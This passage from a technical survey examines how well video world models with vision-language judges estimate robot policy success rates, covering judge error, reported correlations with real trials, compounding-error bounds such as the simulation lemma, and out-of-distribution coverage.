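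A single video model can also cover many tasks and robots. Quevedo and colleagues trained theirs on data from nine robots, arguing that all tasks share one physical world. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this argument. Tu, Wang and colleagues trained a video model, HF-WM, on about 45,000 robot-arm trajectories and 83,000 recordings of human hands. Adding the human recordings reduced the perceptual difference between generated and real robot video from 0.120 to 0.093 on a standard scale, even though hands look and move differently from grippers. But knowing the shared physics isn't enough to determine properties that an image doesn't show, such as the force needed to open a particular drawer.

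### The judge as a second source of error

In the older benchmarks, the reward was part of the logged data or a known function of the state. Here a vision-language model has to infer it from generated images. Leaving out sampling error, the total error is

V̂ − V = (V̂ − V_video) + (V_video − V)

where V_video is the success rate that a perfect judge would give the generated videos. The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the world model's.

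Suppose the judge accepts a share a of true successes and a share b of true failures. Its estimate is then

V̂ = a·V_video + b·(1 − V_video) = b + (a − b)·V_video

In the tests of the first version, GPT-4o accepted 95% of successes in videos from the LIBERO simulator and 81% in real robot videos, and it rarely accepted a failure. Other judges can accept failures more often. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, repeated WorldGym's evaluation with new world models and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. When they first checked it on 48 real episodes labelled by people, it accepted all 24 successes but also 6 of the 24 failures. With so few failures, the true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

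With a = 1 and b = 0.25, two policies that succeed in 20% and 70% of the generated videos would score 0.40 and 0.775. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.375. The order is guaranteed to be right only if a and b are the same for every policy. If one policy tends to fail by dropping the object just beside the plate, and another tends to fail by never touching it, the judge will probably count more of the first policy's failures as successes.

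The two errors can also cancel. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of real trials, but the world model loses track of some objects, so only 60% of the generated videos show a success. The same judge would then report a success rate of 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, which matches the real rate despite both errors. A team therefore needs to test the judge separately, preferably on generated video, where visual errors may cause it to misjudge the outcome. Both checks above used real or simulator video. To try to limit judging errors, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* gives its judge a written rubric, and Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* uses human graders.

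### WorldGym's agreement with real robots

The 2026 comparison covers three policies on 17 tasks, with ten real trials per task. Papernotes gives the overall success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average difference is 3.3 percentage points. With 170 real trials per policy, the real success rates have standard errors of about 3 points, so even a perfect simulator would typically differ from them by about this much. The result is as good as this test could show, but it doesn't rule out a bias of a few points.

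The ranking is also correct, but only OpenVLA's first place is a real test, because OpenVLA is much better than the other two policies. Octo and RT-1-X differ by 1.5 points in the real trials, which could easily be due to chance.

Simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly when averaged by policy even if they agree much less on individual tasks. Their Pearson correlation is 0.78 when they are compared task by task. Averaging over the tasks first raises it to 0.99, but leaves only three data points, one per policy. This second correlation would still be 0.98 if the simulated scores of RT-1-X and Octo were swapped, because OpenVLA's large lead dominates the calculation.

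Papernotes also describes tests with more policies. WorldGym scored the current OpenVLA at 67.4% and an early version at 27.6%, and two other policies' scores rose steadily during training. These results are plausible but weaker evidence, because later checkpoints are usually better and an evaluator needs little accuracy to detect a large improvement.

Scardecchia and Yang (who also worked on WorldGym) found lower agreement on the same three policies and 17 tasks. They trained five world models that differed in how they compress images, and ran 510 rollouts per policy in each. The correlations over the 51 combinations of policy and task ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, with standard errors of 0.07 to 0.10. Doubling the training time for three of the models gave correlations of 0.61 to 0.69. The world models and the judge both differed from the original ones, so it is unclear why the correlations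 were below 0.78. For RT-1-X alone, the correlation across tasks was between 0.01 and 0.24, so the simulated scores were almost no help in predicting which tasks it could do.

Scardecchia and Yang also tested a faster setting, with two denoising steps instead of ten. The correlation for three of the five models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. Their scores no longer separated good policies from bad ones, and they ranked Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA's real success rate is 50 points higher. Within each policy, however, the correlation across tasks changed by at most 0.14, so the scores still separated easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before.

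The other two models kept correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 and ranked the policies in the correct order. Scardecchia and Yang had trained the image compression in these two models with an extra objective. In one model, the objective was to make the next compressed frame easy to predict, and in the other it was to make the robot's action recoverable from consecutive frames. Agreement measured at one sampling setting may not hold at another, so a team that changes the settings to save computation should check the policy ranking again.

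### Familiar actions scored too low, unfamiliar ones too high

The first version of WorldGym had a bias that depended on the policy. Quevedo and colleagues had used OpenVLA to collect part of the world model's training data, so that data included actions like OpenVLA's. They ran OpenVLA on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 32 rollouts per group. They also added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions to create policies that were less like the training data. The true success rates come from the LIBERO simulator, not real robots.

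| Policy | Tasks | True success rate | World model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.1 | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.2 | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.5 | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

All four estimates for the familiar policy are too low, and all three for the noisy policies are too high. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but the ranking is wrong when the two halves of the table are combined. The four estimates for ordinary OpenVLA average 0.42, below the 0.50 for the version with a little noise, while the true rates are 0.67 and 0.09. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the model could not distinguish a policy that usually succeeds from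 one that nearly always fails. Teams often want to make this kind of comparison, between an established policy whose data trained the model and a new one that behaves differently.

The judge's errors probably explain only a small part of the low scores. In the test on LIBERO videos, the judge missed 5% of successes. At that rate, it would lower a true success rate of 0.91 to about 0.86, but the estimate was 0.69. Most of the gap would then come from the generated videos, unless the judge was much less accurate on them than on the simulator's videos.

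Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the high scores arise because the model is more likely to invent a success when the actions are unfamiliar. If noise moves the gripper slightly to one side, a real grasp may miss, but a model that responds too weakly to the exact action may still generate a successful grasp. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* similarly argues that current video models in general treat actions as background information instead of as the cause of what happens next, even when the training data include many failures. Video models do use the actions to some extent. When Scardecchia and Yang gave their models the actions from a different clip, the pixel error on familiar data rose by 62% to 102%. But a model can pass this test and still miss the effect of a one-centimetre deviation.

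The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions the bias. The three errors in its comparison with real robots are −3.0, +3.8 and −3.2 points, with no consistent direction. During training, the later model's developers hid the actions for some videos. When the model generates a rollout, it compares its predictions with and without the actions and amplifies the difference, which may help reduce the bias.

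This does not show that the bias is gone. The three real-robot policies were trained on the same collection of robot data that WorldGym's developers used, so none was as unfamiliar as OpenVLA with added noise. The reference for comparison also changed from a simulator to real trials. The 2025 result is best read as a warning about new policies, and repeating the noise test with the later model would show how far that warning still applies.

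### Closed-loop rollouts and replayed actions

WorldGym uses closed-loop rollouts, in which the policy chooses each action from the frames the world model has just generated. Some evaluations instead replay actions by giving the world model a complete sequence that the policy produced earlier, so the policy never sees the generated frames.

HF-WM's evaluation is of this second kind. Tu and colleagues used 90 matched sessions for each of six policies from RoboArena, a shared benchmark in which people test general-purpose robot policies on real robots. HF-WM generated the rest of each session's video from the first image and the policy's action sequence, and GPT-5 judged whether the task succeeded. The estimated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of 0.956 with the real ones. The mean absolute error was 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in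 90.

HF-WM's training includes a step that targets failures. Robot datasets mostly contain successes, so Tu and colleagues altered successful action sequences, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm's path. Because no real video of these altered actions exists, they had HF-WM generate several versions and rewarded those that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. In one example, the model showed a cup staying in the air after the gripper opened, but with this training it showed the cup falling. The step reduced the mismatch between the given actions and the generated movement from 0.376 to 0.336 on failed episodes, but only from 0.334 to 0.328 on successful ones. Tu and colleagues report agreement with real trials only for the finished model, so it isn't clear how much this step contributed to that agreement.

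Replaying recorded actions makes the task easier in at least two ways. First, the actions can reveal the outcome. If the arm goes back and closes its gripper a second time, the first grasp probably failed. If it lifts, moves over the plate and opens, the grasp probably held. Second, the recorded actions include every correction the policy made after seeing the real scene, so a small error in the generated video can't change what the policy does next.

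Replay can also be a harsher test than a closed-loop rollout. Suppose the model draws a cup one centimetre too far to the left. A closed-loop policy can reach for the cup where it appears and still succeed, while the recorded actions move the arm to the cup's real position and may miss.

HF-WM's small average error also depends on this matching. Even with a perfect simulator, the success rates from 90 independent rollouts and 90 independent robot trials would differ by chance by about 5 to 6 points on average, for policies that succeed between 20% and 80% of the time. HF-WM's error could be as low as 2.41 points because each video shares its starting scene and actions with a real episode. False successes and false failures also cancel within each success rate, so ten of one and eight of the other would leave a difference of only two sessions.

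Replay is useful for testing a world model because any disagreement comes from the video or the judge, not from the policy's reactions. But it can't replace real trials, because the policy must first run on the robot to record its actions, and by then the real outcome is known. Evaluating a policy before running it on the robot requires a closed loop.

Reka's *WorldModelGym* tests the policy's reactions by running it in the real environment but replacing the images it receives with the world model's predictions. Comparing the policy's return with that of a normal run shows how much the prediction errors harm its behaviour. This test also needs the real environment, so it measures the world model's quality but doesn't save any trials.

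### How much the reported correlations establish

The table lists recent comparisons with real trials. RoboWorld and *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* share a row because the correlations Jeon and Ye's team reported for RoboWorld are the same as those in the paper, which gives the number of rollouts.

| Evaluator | Policies | Tasks and trials | Agreement with real trials |
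|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym (Quevedo and colleagues) | 3 | 17 tasks, 10 real trials per task and policy | r = 0.78, task by task |
| Five world models (Scardecchia and Yang) | 3 | 17 tasks, 510 generated rollouts per policy and model | r = 0.49 to 0.62, task by task |
| HF-WM, with replayed actions (Tu and colleagues) | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | r = 0.983, ρ = 0.956 |
| RoboWorld (Jeon and Ye) | 8 | 4,188 generated rollouts | r = 0.989, ρ = 0.970 |
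| GWM-Robotics (Runway) | 8 | 1,450 generated rollouts | r = 0.95 |
| Veo simulator (Gemini Robotics Team) | 8 | 5 tasks, more than 1,600 real trials | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |

The correlations above 0.9 compare averages for whole policies, while the lower ones compare individual tasks. WorldGym's data give 0.78 when compared by task and 0.99 when compared by policy average, so the table doesn't show that the later models are better.

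A correlation over a handful of policies is also imprecise, however many rollouts lie behind each average. The usual approximation transforms r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For HF-WM, r = 0.983 gives z = 2.38, and six policies give a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.25 to 3.51, which corresponds to correlations from 0.85 to 0.998. For eight policies, the interval is about 0.94 to 0.998 for RoboWorld and 0.74 to 0.99 for Runway's model. The formula assumes that the policies are a random sample from a bell-shaped population. Policies from a leaderboard are not, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

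HF-WM's interval for the correlation, 0.85 to 0.998, is wide enough to matter to a team choosing between policies. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. After correcting for any constant offset or stretch in its scores, the evaluator's typical error would be about 1 point at a correlation of 0.998 and about 11 points at 0.85. An error of 11 points would be too large to choose between two policies whose success rates differ by 5 points.

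The three highest correlations come from HF-WM, RoboWorld and Runway's model. All three used real results from RoboArena, and probably many of the same policies, so the correlations are not independent confirmations. If those policies happen to be easy to tell apart, all three correlations will be higher.

WMBench, the benchmark in *GigaWorld-1*, makes comparisons between world models fairer by testing seven of them on the same eight manipulation tasks with the same data. The data include human-controlled episodes and rollouts from robot policies, so they cover the mistakes that policies make as well as skilled demonstrations. The experiments also compare four ways of giving actions to a model, and include more than 324,000 rollouts. If these were spread evenly, each model would have about 5,800 per task, which would make the sampling error very small. But eight tasks are a small sample of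 what a robot might have to do.

WMBench and one of the models it compares, GigaWorld-1, come from the same team. The team trained GigaWorld-1 on more than 12,000 hours of data and reports that it beat strong baselines by 14.9% on the benchmark's main measure of agreement. The team used what it learned from WMBench to design GigaWorld-1, which gives the model an advantage on that benchmark over models that other groups designed without those findings. The code, model weights and data are public, so other groups can test whether the lead holds on new tasks and policies.

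## How do small prediction errors grow over a long rollout?

During a rollout, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model draws a cup two millimetres too far to the left, it predicts the next step from a scene that is already slightly wrong, and the policy chooses its next action from the same scene. Researchers call the growth of such errors compounding error. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on how far compounding error can shift a policy's estimated value, now known as the simulation lemma.

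### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, the real one and the model. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε, and its next-state distribution is within a total variation distance of δ from the real one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With δ = 0.01, the model can be wrong by at most one percentage point about the chance that the cup slips in the next step, or about any other next-step event. If V is the policy's true value and V_model its exact value inside the model, then

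|V_model − V| ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The proof has four steps:

1. The value of a state is the expected reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state. In reality, V(s) = R(s) + γ E_real[V(s′)]. In the model, V_model(s) = R_model(s) + γ E_model[V_model(s′)].
2. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γ E_model[V(s′)]. The gap is now the sum of a reward error, R(s) − R_model(s), a next-state error, γ(E_real[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)]), and a carried-over gap, γ E_model[V(s′) − V_model(s′)].
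3. The reward error is at most ε. The next-state error compares averages of the same values, which lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Moving a share δ of the probability changes such an average by at most δ/(1−γ), so the next-state error is at most γδ/(1−γ). The carried-over gap is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value gap in any state.
4. This holds in every state, so Δ ≤ ε + γδ/(1−γ) + γΔ. Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

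A wrong state affects every later step, while a wrong reward affects only one, so at γ = 0.99 the lemma multiplies δ by 9,900 and ε by only 100. The limit on the value error grows with the square of the effective horizon (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). With exact rewards and δ = 0.01, the limit is 99. The value can't exceed 100, so the lemma would allow a perfect policy to score 1 in the model.

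### The tight version

The lemma is too pessimistic because it adds a fresh error of δ at every step. After 200 steps at δ = 0.01, it has counted a total of 2.0 in misplaced probability, although there is only 1.0 to misplace. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking how much the real and modelled state distributions still overlap:

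1. To find the overlap of two distributions, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add them up. The result equals 1 minus the total variation distance. From any one state, the real and modelled next-state distributions therefore overlap by at least 1−δ.
2. Both rollouts start in the same state, so their overlap is 1. At each later step, at least a share 1−δ of the overlapping probability moves to the same next states in both. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t.
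3. Where the distributions overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. Everywhere else, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The reward gap at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1−ε)(1−δ)^t.
4. Multiplying each gap by γᵗ and adding them all up gives

|V_model − V| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε)/(1−γ(1−δ))

For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and exact rewards, this is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 50. The table compares the two limits for other errors.

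| Error per step, δ | Simulation lemma | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The two limits nearly agree when δ is much smaller than 1−γ, and Lobel and Parr show that the old limit is the best linear approximation for small errors.

No smaller limit is possible if the analyst knows only δ and ε. Lobel and Parr prove this with a two-state example. In a robot version of it, a real gripper holds a cup forever and earns a reward of 1 at each step. In the model, the cup has a 1% chance of vanishing at each step and never comes back. The true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.25, which is exactly the largest gap that the formula allows. The model's error works like a second discount factor and cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

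### Tasks with one verdict at the end

If the only reward is a verdict of success or failure at the end, only the final overlap matters. After H steps it is at least (1−δ)^H, so the success rate in the model can differ from the real one by at most

1 − (1−δ)^H

For δ = 0.01, this is 0.22 after 25 steps, 0.39 after 50 and 0.99 after 500. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, a team would need a δ of about 0.001 for a 50-step task and 0.0001 for a 500-step task.

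If the judge has probability ε of being wrong about any video, the limit rises to 1 − (1−ε)(1−δ)^H. With ε = 0.05 and 50 steps, it rises only from 0.39 to 0.43, because the judge's error counts once per video rather than at every step, as the world model's does.

### What the worst case does and doesn't predict

The formulas correctly show that a per-step error that is harmless over 25 steps can be ruinous over 500, but they don't predict how large a particular model's error will be. The gap reaches the limit only if a rollout never recovers once it goes wrong and every mistake pushes the score in the same direction. In practice, a cup that appears a centimetre out of place may still end up on the plate, and false successes can offset false failures.

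In RoboWorld, Jeon and Ye ran each policy for 30 seconds, or 450 frames at 15 frames per second. If δ were 0.01 per frame, the formula would allow an error of up to 0.99 in the success rate, yet the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with real results across eight policies. Correlation ignores any error that shifts every policy's score equally, and the formulas don't show whether the errors are of this kind.

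δ is also hard to measure. In the lemma, it is the largest error in any state, including states that never appear in the log, while a training loss measures the average error on logged states. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a penalty for the difference between the target and behaviour policies, so the result depends on coverage.

Total variation has a more basic problem with camera images. When the world is nearly deterministic, there is almost exactly one correct next frame. If a model generates that frame with one pixel slightly too dark, it has put all its probability on a different image. The two distributions then have no overlap, so δ is 1 and the limit on the success-rate error is 1 after a single step. A frame in which the cup has disappeared also gives a δ of 1, so total variation can't distinguish a trivial flaw from a serious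 one. Luo and colleagues note that Wasserstein distance handles such cases better. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a cup drawn one millimetre out of place gives a distance of one millimetre.

### A bound for smooth, deterministic dynamics

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use distances of this kind. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the state and action, and that the policy's action is a fixed function of the state. They also assume that the dynamics, policy and reward are smooth, so that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a constant multiple of that change. The constants are L_f for the dynamics, L_π for the policy and L_r for the reward. Let e be the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one.

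If the real and modelled states are a distance d apart after t steps, the policy's actions differ by at most L_π·d. The dynamics stretch both differences by at most L_f, and the model adds a new error of up to e:

d_next ≤ L·d + e, where L = L_f(1 + L_π)

Everything depends on L. With a new error of 1 mm per step, the distance never exceeds 10 mm if L = 0.9. It can reach 50 mm after 50 steps if L = 1, and more than a metre if L = 1.1. Converting distances to rewards and adding them up gives

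|V_model − V| ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)e / ((1−γ)(1−γL))

The formula applies only if γL is below 1, and Timor and colleagues leave open the case where it is 1 or more. The formula held on all 525 small artificial control problems they checked. The limit it gives was typically about 65 times the actual gap, although on a few problems the gap almost reached the limit.

Robot manipulation rarely meets the condition. An object at rest stays where it is, so if its position differs by 1 cm between two scenes, it will still differ by 1 cm at the next step. L_f is therefore at least 1, and with γ = 0.99, γL stays below 1 only if L_π is below about 0.01. The policy would have to take almost the same actions in every scene. Contact makes L_f much larger, because a 1 mm difference in position can determine whether a grip holds.

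The formula also treats every reaction of the policy as a source of growth, although a policy's reactions often correct errors. Suppose a gripper is a distance s from its target, and the policy halves that distance at each step by moving −s/2. Here L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so L is 1.5 and the bound doesn't apply. But each step also halves any existing gap between the real and modelled positions, so with a new error of 1 mm per step, the gap stays below 2 mm. Errors that the policy can see and correct are therefore much less dangerous than errors such as a dropped or vanished object.

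### Short rollouts from real states

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding error and concludes that they help but none eliminates it. The simplest is to stop the rollout early. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this in model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a method for training policies. MBPO picks a real state from the log at random, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and adds the predicted transitions to the training data. A learned Q function estimates the rewards beyond those k steps, so no rollout has to cover a whole episode.

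Their analysis shows what determines k. Let p be the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and let δ be the model's error per step under the new policy. With rewards of at most 1, their result simplifies to

true return ≥ return from branched rollouts − (2/(1−γ)) · (γᵏp/(1−γ) + kδ)

Each additional step in the model lowers the policy term by γᵏp and raises the model term by δ, so longer rollouts improve the guarantee only while γᵏp is larger than δ. For γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.08, the best length is 23 steps. If δ is larger than p, the best length is zero. An earlier version of the analysis assumed that the model's error grows with p at the worst possible rate, which made the best length always zero. Janner and colleagues then found by measurement that the error grew more slowly with p when the model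 was trained on more data.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 1,000-step episodes, increasing the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training gave the best results. Keeping it at 1 step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the policy to learn from.

An evaluator of whole tasks can't simply use short branched rollouts. If the only reward comes at the end, a ten-step rollout from the middle of a task returns 0 for almost every policy, good or bad. Adding a Q function to estimate the remaining return brings back the drawbacks of fitted Q-evaluation. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related problem in training, where the policy that scores best in extremely short branched rollouts takes the immediate reward and ignores later rewards.

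The starting states are also a problem. MBPO keeps collecting data with the policy it is training, so its logged states are close to those the policy will meet, but in off-policy evaluation the log comes from other policies. If a rollout starts with the cup already in the gripper, it shows what the target policy would do next, but not whether that policy would have picked up the cup. Cutting a 500-step task into 50 short pieces doesn't help, because each piece has to start where the target policy ended the previous one, and without a real trial only the model can supply that state.

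### Training a model on its own outputs

Another remedy keeps the long rollout but trains the model to correct its own errors. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) analyses Hallucinated Replay, which gives the model one of its own flawed predictions as input and trains it to output the true next state. The paper proves an error bound in which this ability to self-correct is more closely related to the agent's final performance than one-step accuracy is.

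In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) train the model on newly collected real data. Their method, DAgger, fits a model, finds a good policy for it, runs that policy in the real system, adds the results to the data and repeats. It balances this new data evenly with data from general exploration, which the model could otherwise neglect. Ross and Bagnell guarantee that DAgger either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen type fits all the collected data well. An evaluator that works only from logs can't use DAgger, because each round needs real trials. A team that already tests some policies on robots can at least add those trials to the world model's training data.

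Video models have the problem that Talvitie described. They are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which they predict the next frames from real earlier frames, but in a rollout they predict from frames they generated themselves. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, argue that more training of this kind can't solve the problem, because the training histories never contain the model's errors. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) also argues that more data alone is not an effective remedy. More data can still reduce the error at each step, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from a bad frame.

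Jeon and Ye explain a drawback of training evaluators on generated frames. Suppose a generated frame shows the gripper 2 cm too far to the left, and the recorded action moves it 1 cm to the right. The training target is the real next frame, where the gripper is 3 cm to the right of its position in the generated frame. The model learns to jump back to the real video and to rely less on the action. Its videos may look better, but an evaluator must respond accurately to the actions, including bad ones.

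Jeon and Ye's remedy, Step Forcing, mixes two kinds of training example. In some, the model partly cleans up noisy earlier frames itself and then predicts from the imperfect result. In the others, the earlier frames are real video with noise added, so the action still matches what happens next. They compared methods on a small robot-pushing dataset, training on 15-frame clips and generating 30 frames. On the frames beyond the training length, Step Forcing scored 0.077 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference from the real video where lower is better. Teacher forcing scored 0.106, and a method that trains entirely on generated histories scored 0.108, so training on generated histories alone brought no benefit over teacher forcing in this test.

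### Generating frames in blocks

Luo and colleagues describe multi-step models, which take the current state and a sequence of h actions and output the next h states together. The model uses its own predictions as input only between blocks, so a 70-frame rollout in blocks of five does this 13 times instead of 69. But predicting five steps at once is harder than predicting one. At δ = 0.01 per step, five single steps can accumulate a total variation error of 0.049, so a five-step block improves the guarantee only if its own error is smaller than that.

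The policy also limits the length of a block. In a closed-loop rollout, the model can generate a block of five frames only after the policy has chosen five actions, and the policy can't react to anything that happens during them. This is realistic if the policy also commits to five actions at a time on the real robot. If it normally observes the scene before every action, the rollout tests a less responsive policy.

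### Persistent Robot World Models

Bardhan and colleagues combine blocks with training on generated histories. They start from Ctrl-World, which generates five frames at a time for three cameras, two fixed and one on the robot's wrist. Its inputs are six earlier frames and the positions of the robot's hand, including the positions it should reach next. Each round of the additional training has four steps:

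1. Starting from one real observation, the model generates between zero and nine blocks and uses its own frames as history. The number is random, so the model meets both slightly and badly damaged histories.
2. From this shared history, it generates 16 alternative next blocks.
3. The training program compares each alternative with the real video, using LPIPS and two other measures of image similarity averaged over the three cameras. It then scores the 16 relative to one another.
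4. It selects the five best and five worst, and adjusts the model towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

The training took two days on eight GPUs and changed only a small set of added weights and the part of the network that takes the actions as input.

Bardhan and colleagues tested the new model on held-out recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm data. They replayed the recorded actions for 14 blocks, about 11 seconds of video. Compared with the old model, the new one lowered LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.070 for the fixed cameras and from 0.310 to 0.277 for the wrist camera. Its video was closer to the real video in about 98% of paired comparisons. The training directly optimised these measures, but human raters also preferred the new videos, by 174 votes to 43. Both models still got worse during the rollout, though the new one did so more slowly.

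Choosing between alternatives added little to the benefit of generated histories. When Bardhan and colleagues trained the model on generated histories only to reproduce the real frames, LPIPS for the fixed cameras was 0.119, compared with 0.116 for the full method. Jeon and Ye's concern about actions also applies here, since the alternatives that return to the real video score best. The concern is less serious for the arm, because Ctrl-World receives the positions that the hand should reach, and a correct model should bring the hand there whatever the earlier frames show. It receives no such positions for objects that have drifted out of place.

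The evidence that the method improves policy evaluation is much weaker. Bardhan and colleagues ran three policies on three tasks: putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl and rotating a marker. They used five real and 11 generated rollouts for each combination of policy and task, and gave partial credit for progress. The Pearson correlation with the real scores was 0.822 for the new model and 0.796 for Ctrl-World. With only nine combinations, the approximate 95% interval around 0.822 runs from 0.35 to 0.96, too wide to establish which model is better. MMRV fell from 0.053 to 0.006, but a single reordered pair of policies with a real gap of about 0.2 could account for that. Both models also tended to make the tasks easier than they were in reality.

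Later work has reduced the drift further. In Jeon and Ye's tests on 20-second replays, Step Forcing had a lower LPIPS than the model of Bardhan and colleagues and generated frames faster (15.3 per second versus 5.7, with the same number of denoising steps). *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) tests another method, ReCAP, on 64-frame replays. On data from Google's RT-1 robots, ReCAP lowered LPIPS at the last frame from 0.233 to 0.204. Jeon and Ye still consider long tasks with sustained contact a weakness of current models, because the model has to keep an object consistent for as long as the robot handles it.

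## What happens when the evaluated policy leaves the data?

The limits in the previous section depend on the model's error per step, which teams usually estimate on logged episodes held out of training. Testing on these episodes shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data, but they come from the same behaviour policies as the rest of the log. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of situations those policies reached, and the target policy may reach others.

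### How a good average can hide large errors

Suppose a world model's next-step predictions are wrong 0.1% of the time on held-out data. All of the errors occur in the 1% of steps where the gripper holds a cup by the rim, and the model is wrong on 10% of those steps. If a new policy holds cups by the rim in half of its steps, the model will be wrong on 0.5 × 10% = 5% of all steps, which is 50 times the held-out rate.

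If the only reward is a correct verdict at the end, the errors over a rollout add up to a limit on the error in the success rate:

|V_model − V| ≤ H × (average error on the steps the policy takes)

Over 25 steps, this limit is 0.025 for a policy that behaves like the data and 1.25 for the new one. A success rate can't be off by more than 1, so a limit of 1.25 is useless. The tight limit from the previous section isn't much better. If every rollout spends half its steps holding the rim, the success rate could still be off by about 0.73.

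Splitting the held-out data by situation would expose the problem, while a larger held-out set would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. Among 10,000 held-out steps, about 100 would involve the rim, and the model would be wrong on about 10 of them. But the team has to know which situations to separate, and if no logged robot ever held a cup by the rim, the held-out data would contain no such steps.

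### Concentrability

The concentrability coefficient, C, measures this kind of mismatch. Let d(s, a) be how often the target policy is in state s and takes action a in the real environment, and let μ(s, a) be how often the same pair appears in the data. Then

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines C this way for a fixed evaluated policy, with a separate ratio for each time step. Because no pair is more than C times as common under the target policy as in the data, the average error can grow by a factor of C at most:

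|V_model − V| ≤ H × C × (average error on the data)

In the example, C is 0.5/0.01 = 50 if the new policy encounters the same mix of situations within each group as the data contain. If a policy matches the data exactly, C is 1. If the policy ever reaches a state and action that the data lack, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Each target policy has its own C. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that C can be small for every possible policy only if the data cover all states and actions. No robot log covers them all, so a team can only hope that C is small for the policies it wants to test.

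A small C is enough for a dynamics model that is accurate on the data, by the formula above, but it may not be enough for fitted Q-evaluation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that if we know only that the chosen type of function can represent the target policy's true values, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with C and the horizon. However, as noted earlier, a dynamics model has the harder prediction task, because it must predict a whole next state rather than a single value.

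C is a pessimistic measure because it ignores what the model has learned. A model may predict correctly in a situation missing from its training data by generalising from similar ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes an alternative, the ratio of the model's error under the policy to its error on the data. In the cup example this ratio is also 50, because all the errors lie where the new policy goes. If the same errors were spread evenly over all situations, the ratio would be 1, but C would still be 50. Pretraining on other data could lower the error ratio even if the log for the task stays the same.

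### A bound with two terms

To calculate C, a team would have to know where the target policy goes in reality. It is easier to compare how the two policies choose actions. Janner and colleagues' analysis of MBPO includes a bound for full rollouts that uses this comparison. Let δ_data be the model's average error on the behaviour policy's states and actions, and let p again be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action choices in any state. With rewards of at most 1, Janner and colleagues' result simplifies to

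V ≥ V_model − (2γδ_data + 4p) / (1−γ)²

The δ_data term is the model's error on the logged data, and more training data can reduce it. The p term remains even if the model is perfect on that data, because it covers the worst possible errors wherever the target policy departs from the logged behaviour. In the similar bound from Luo and colleagues, both terms also grow with the square of the effective horizon.

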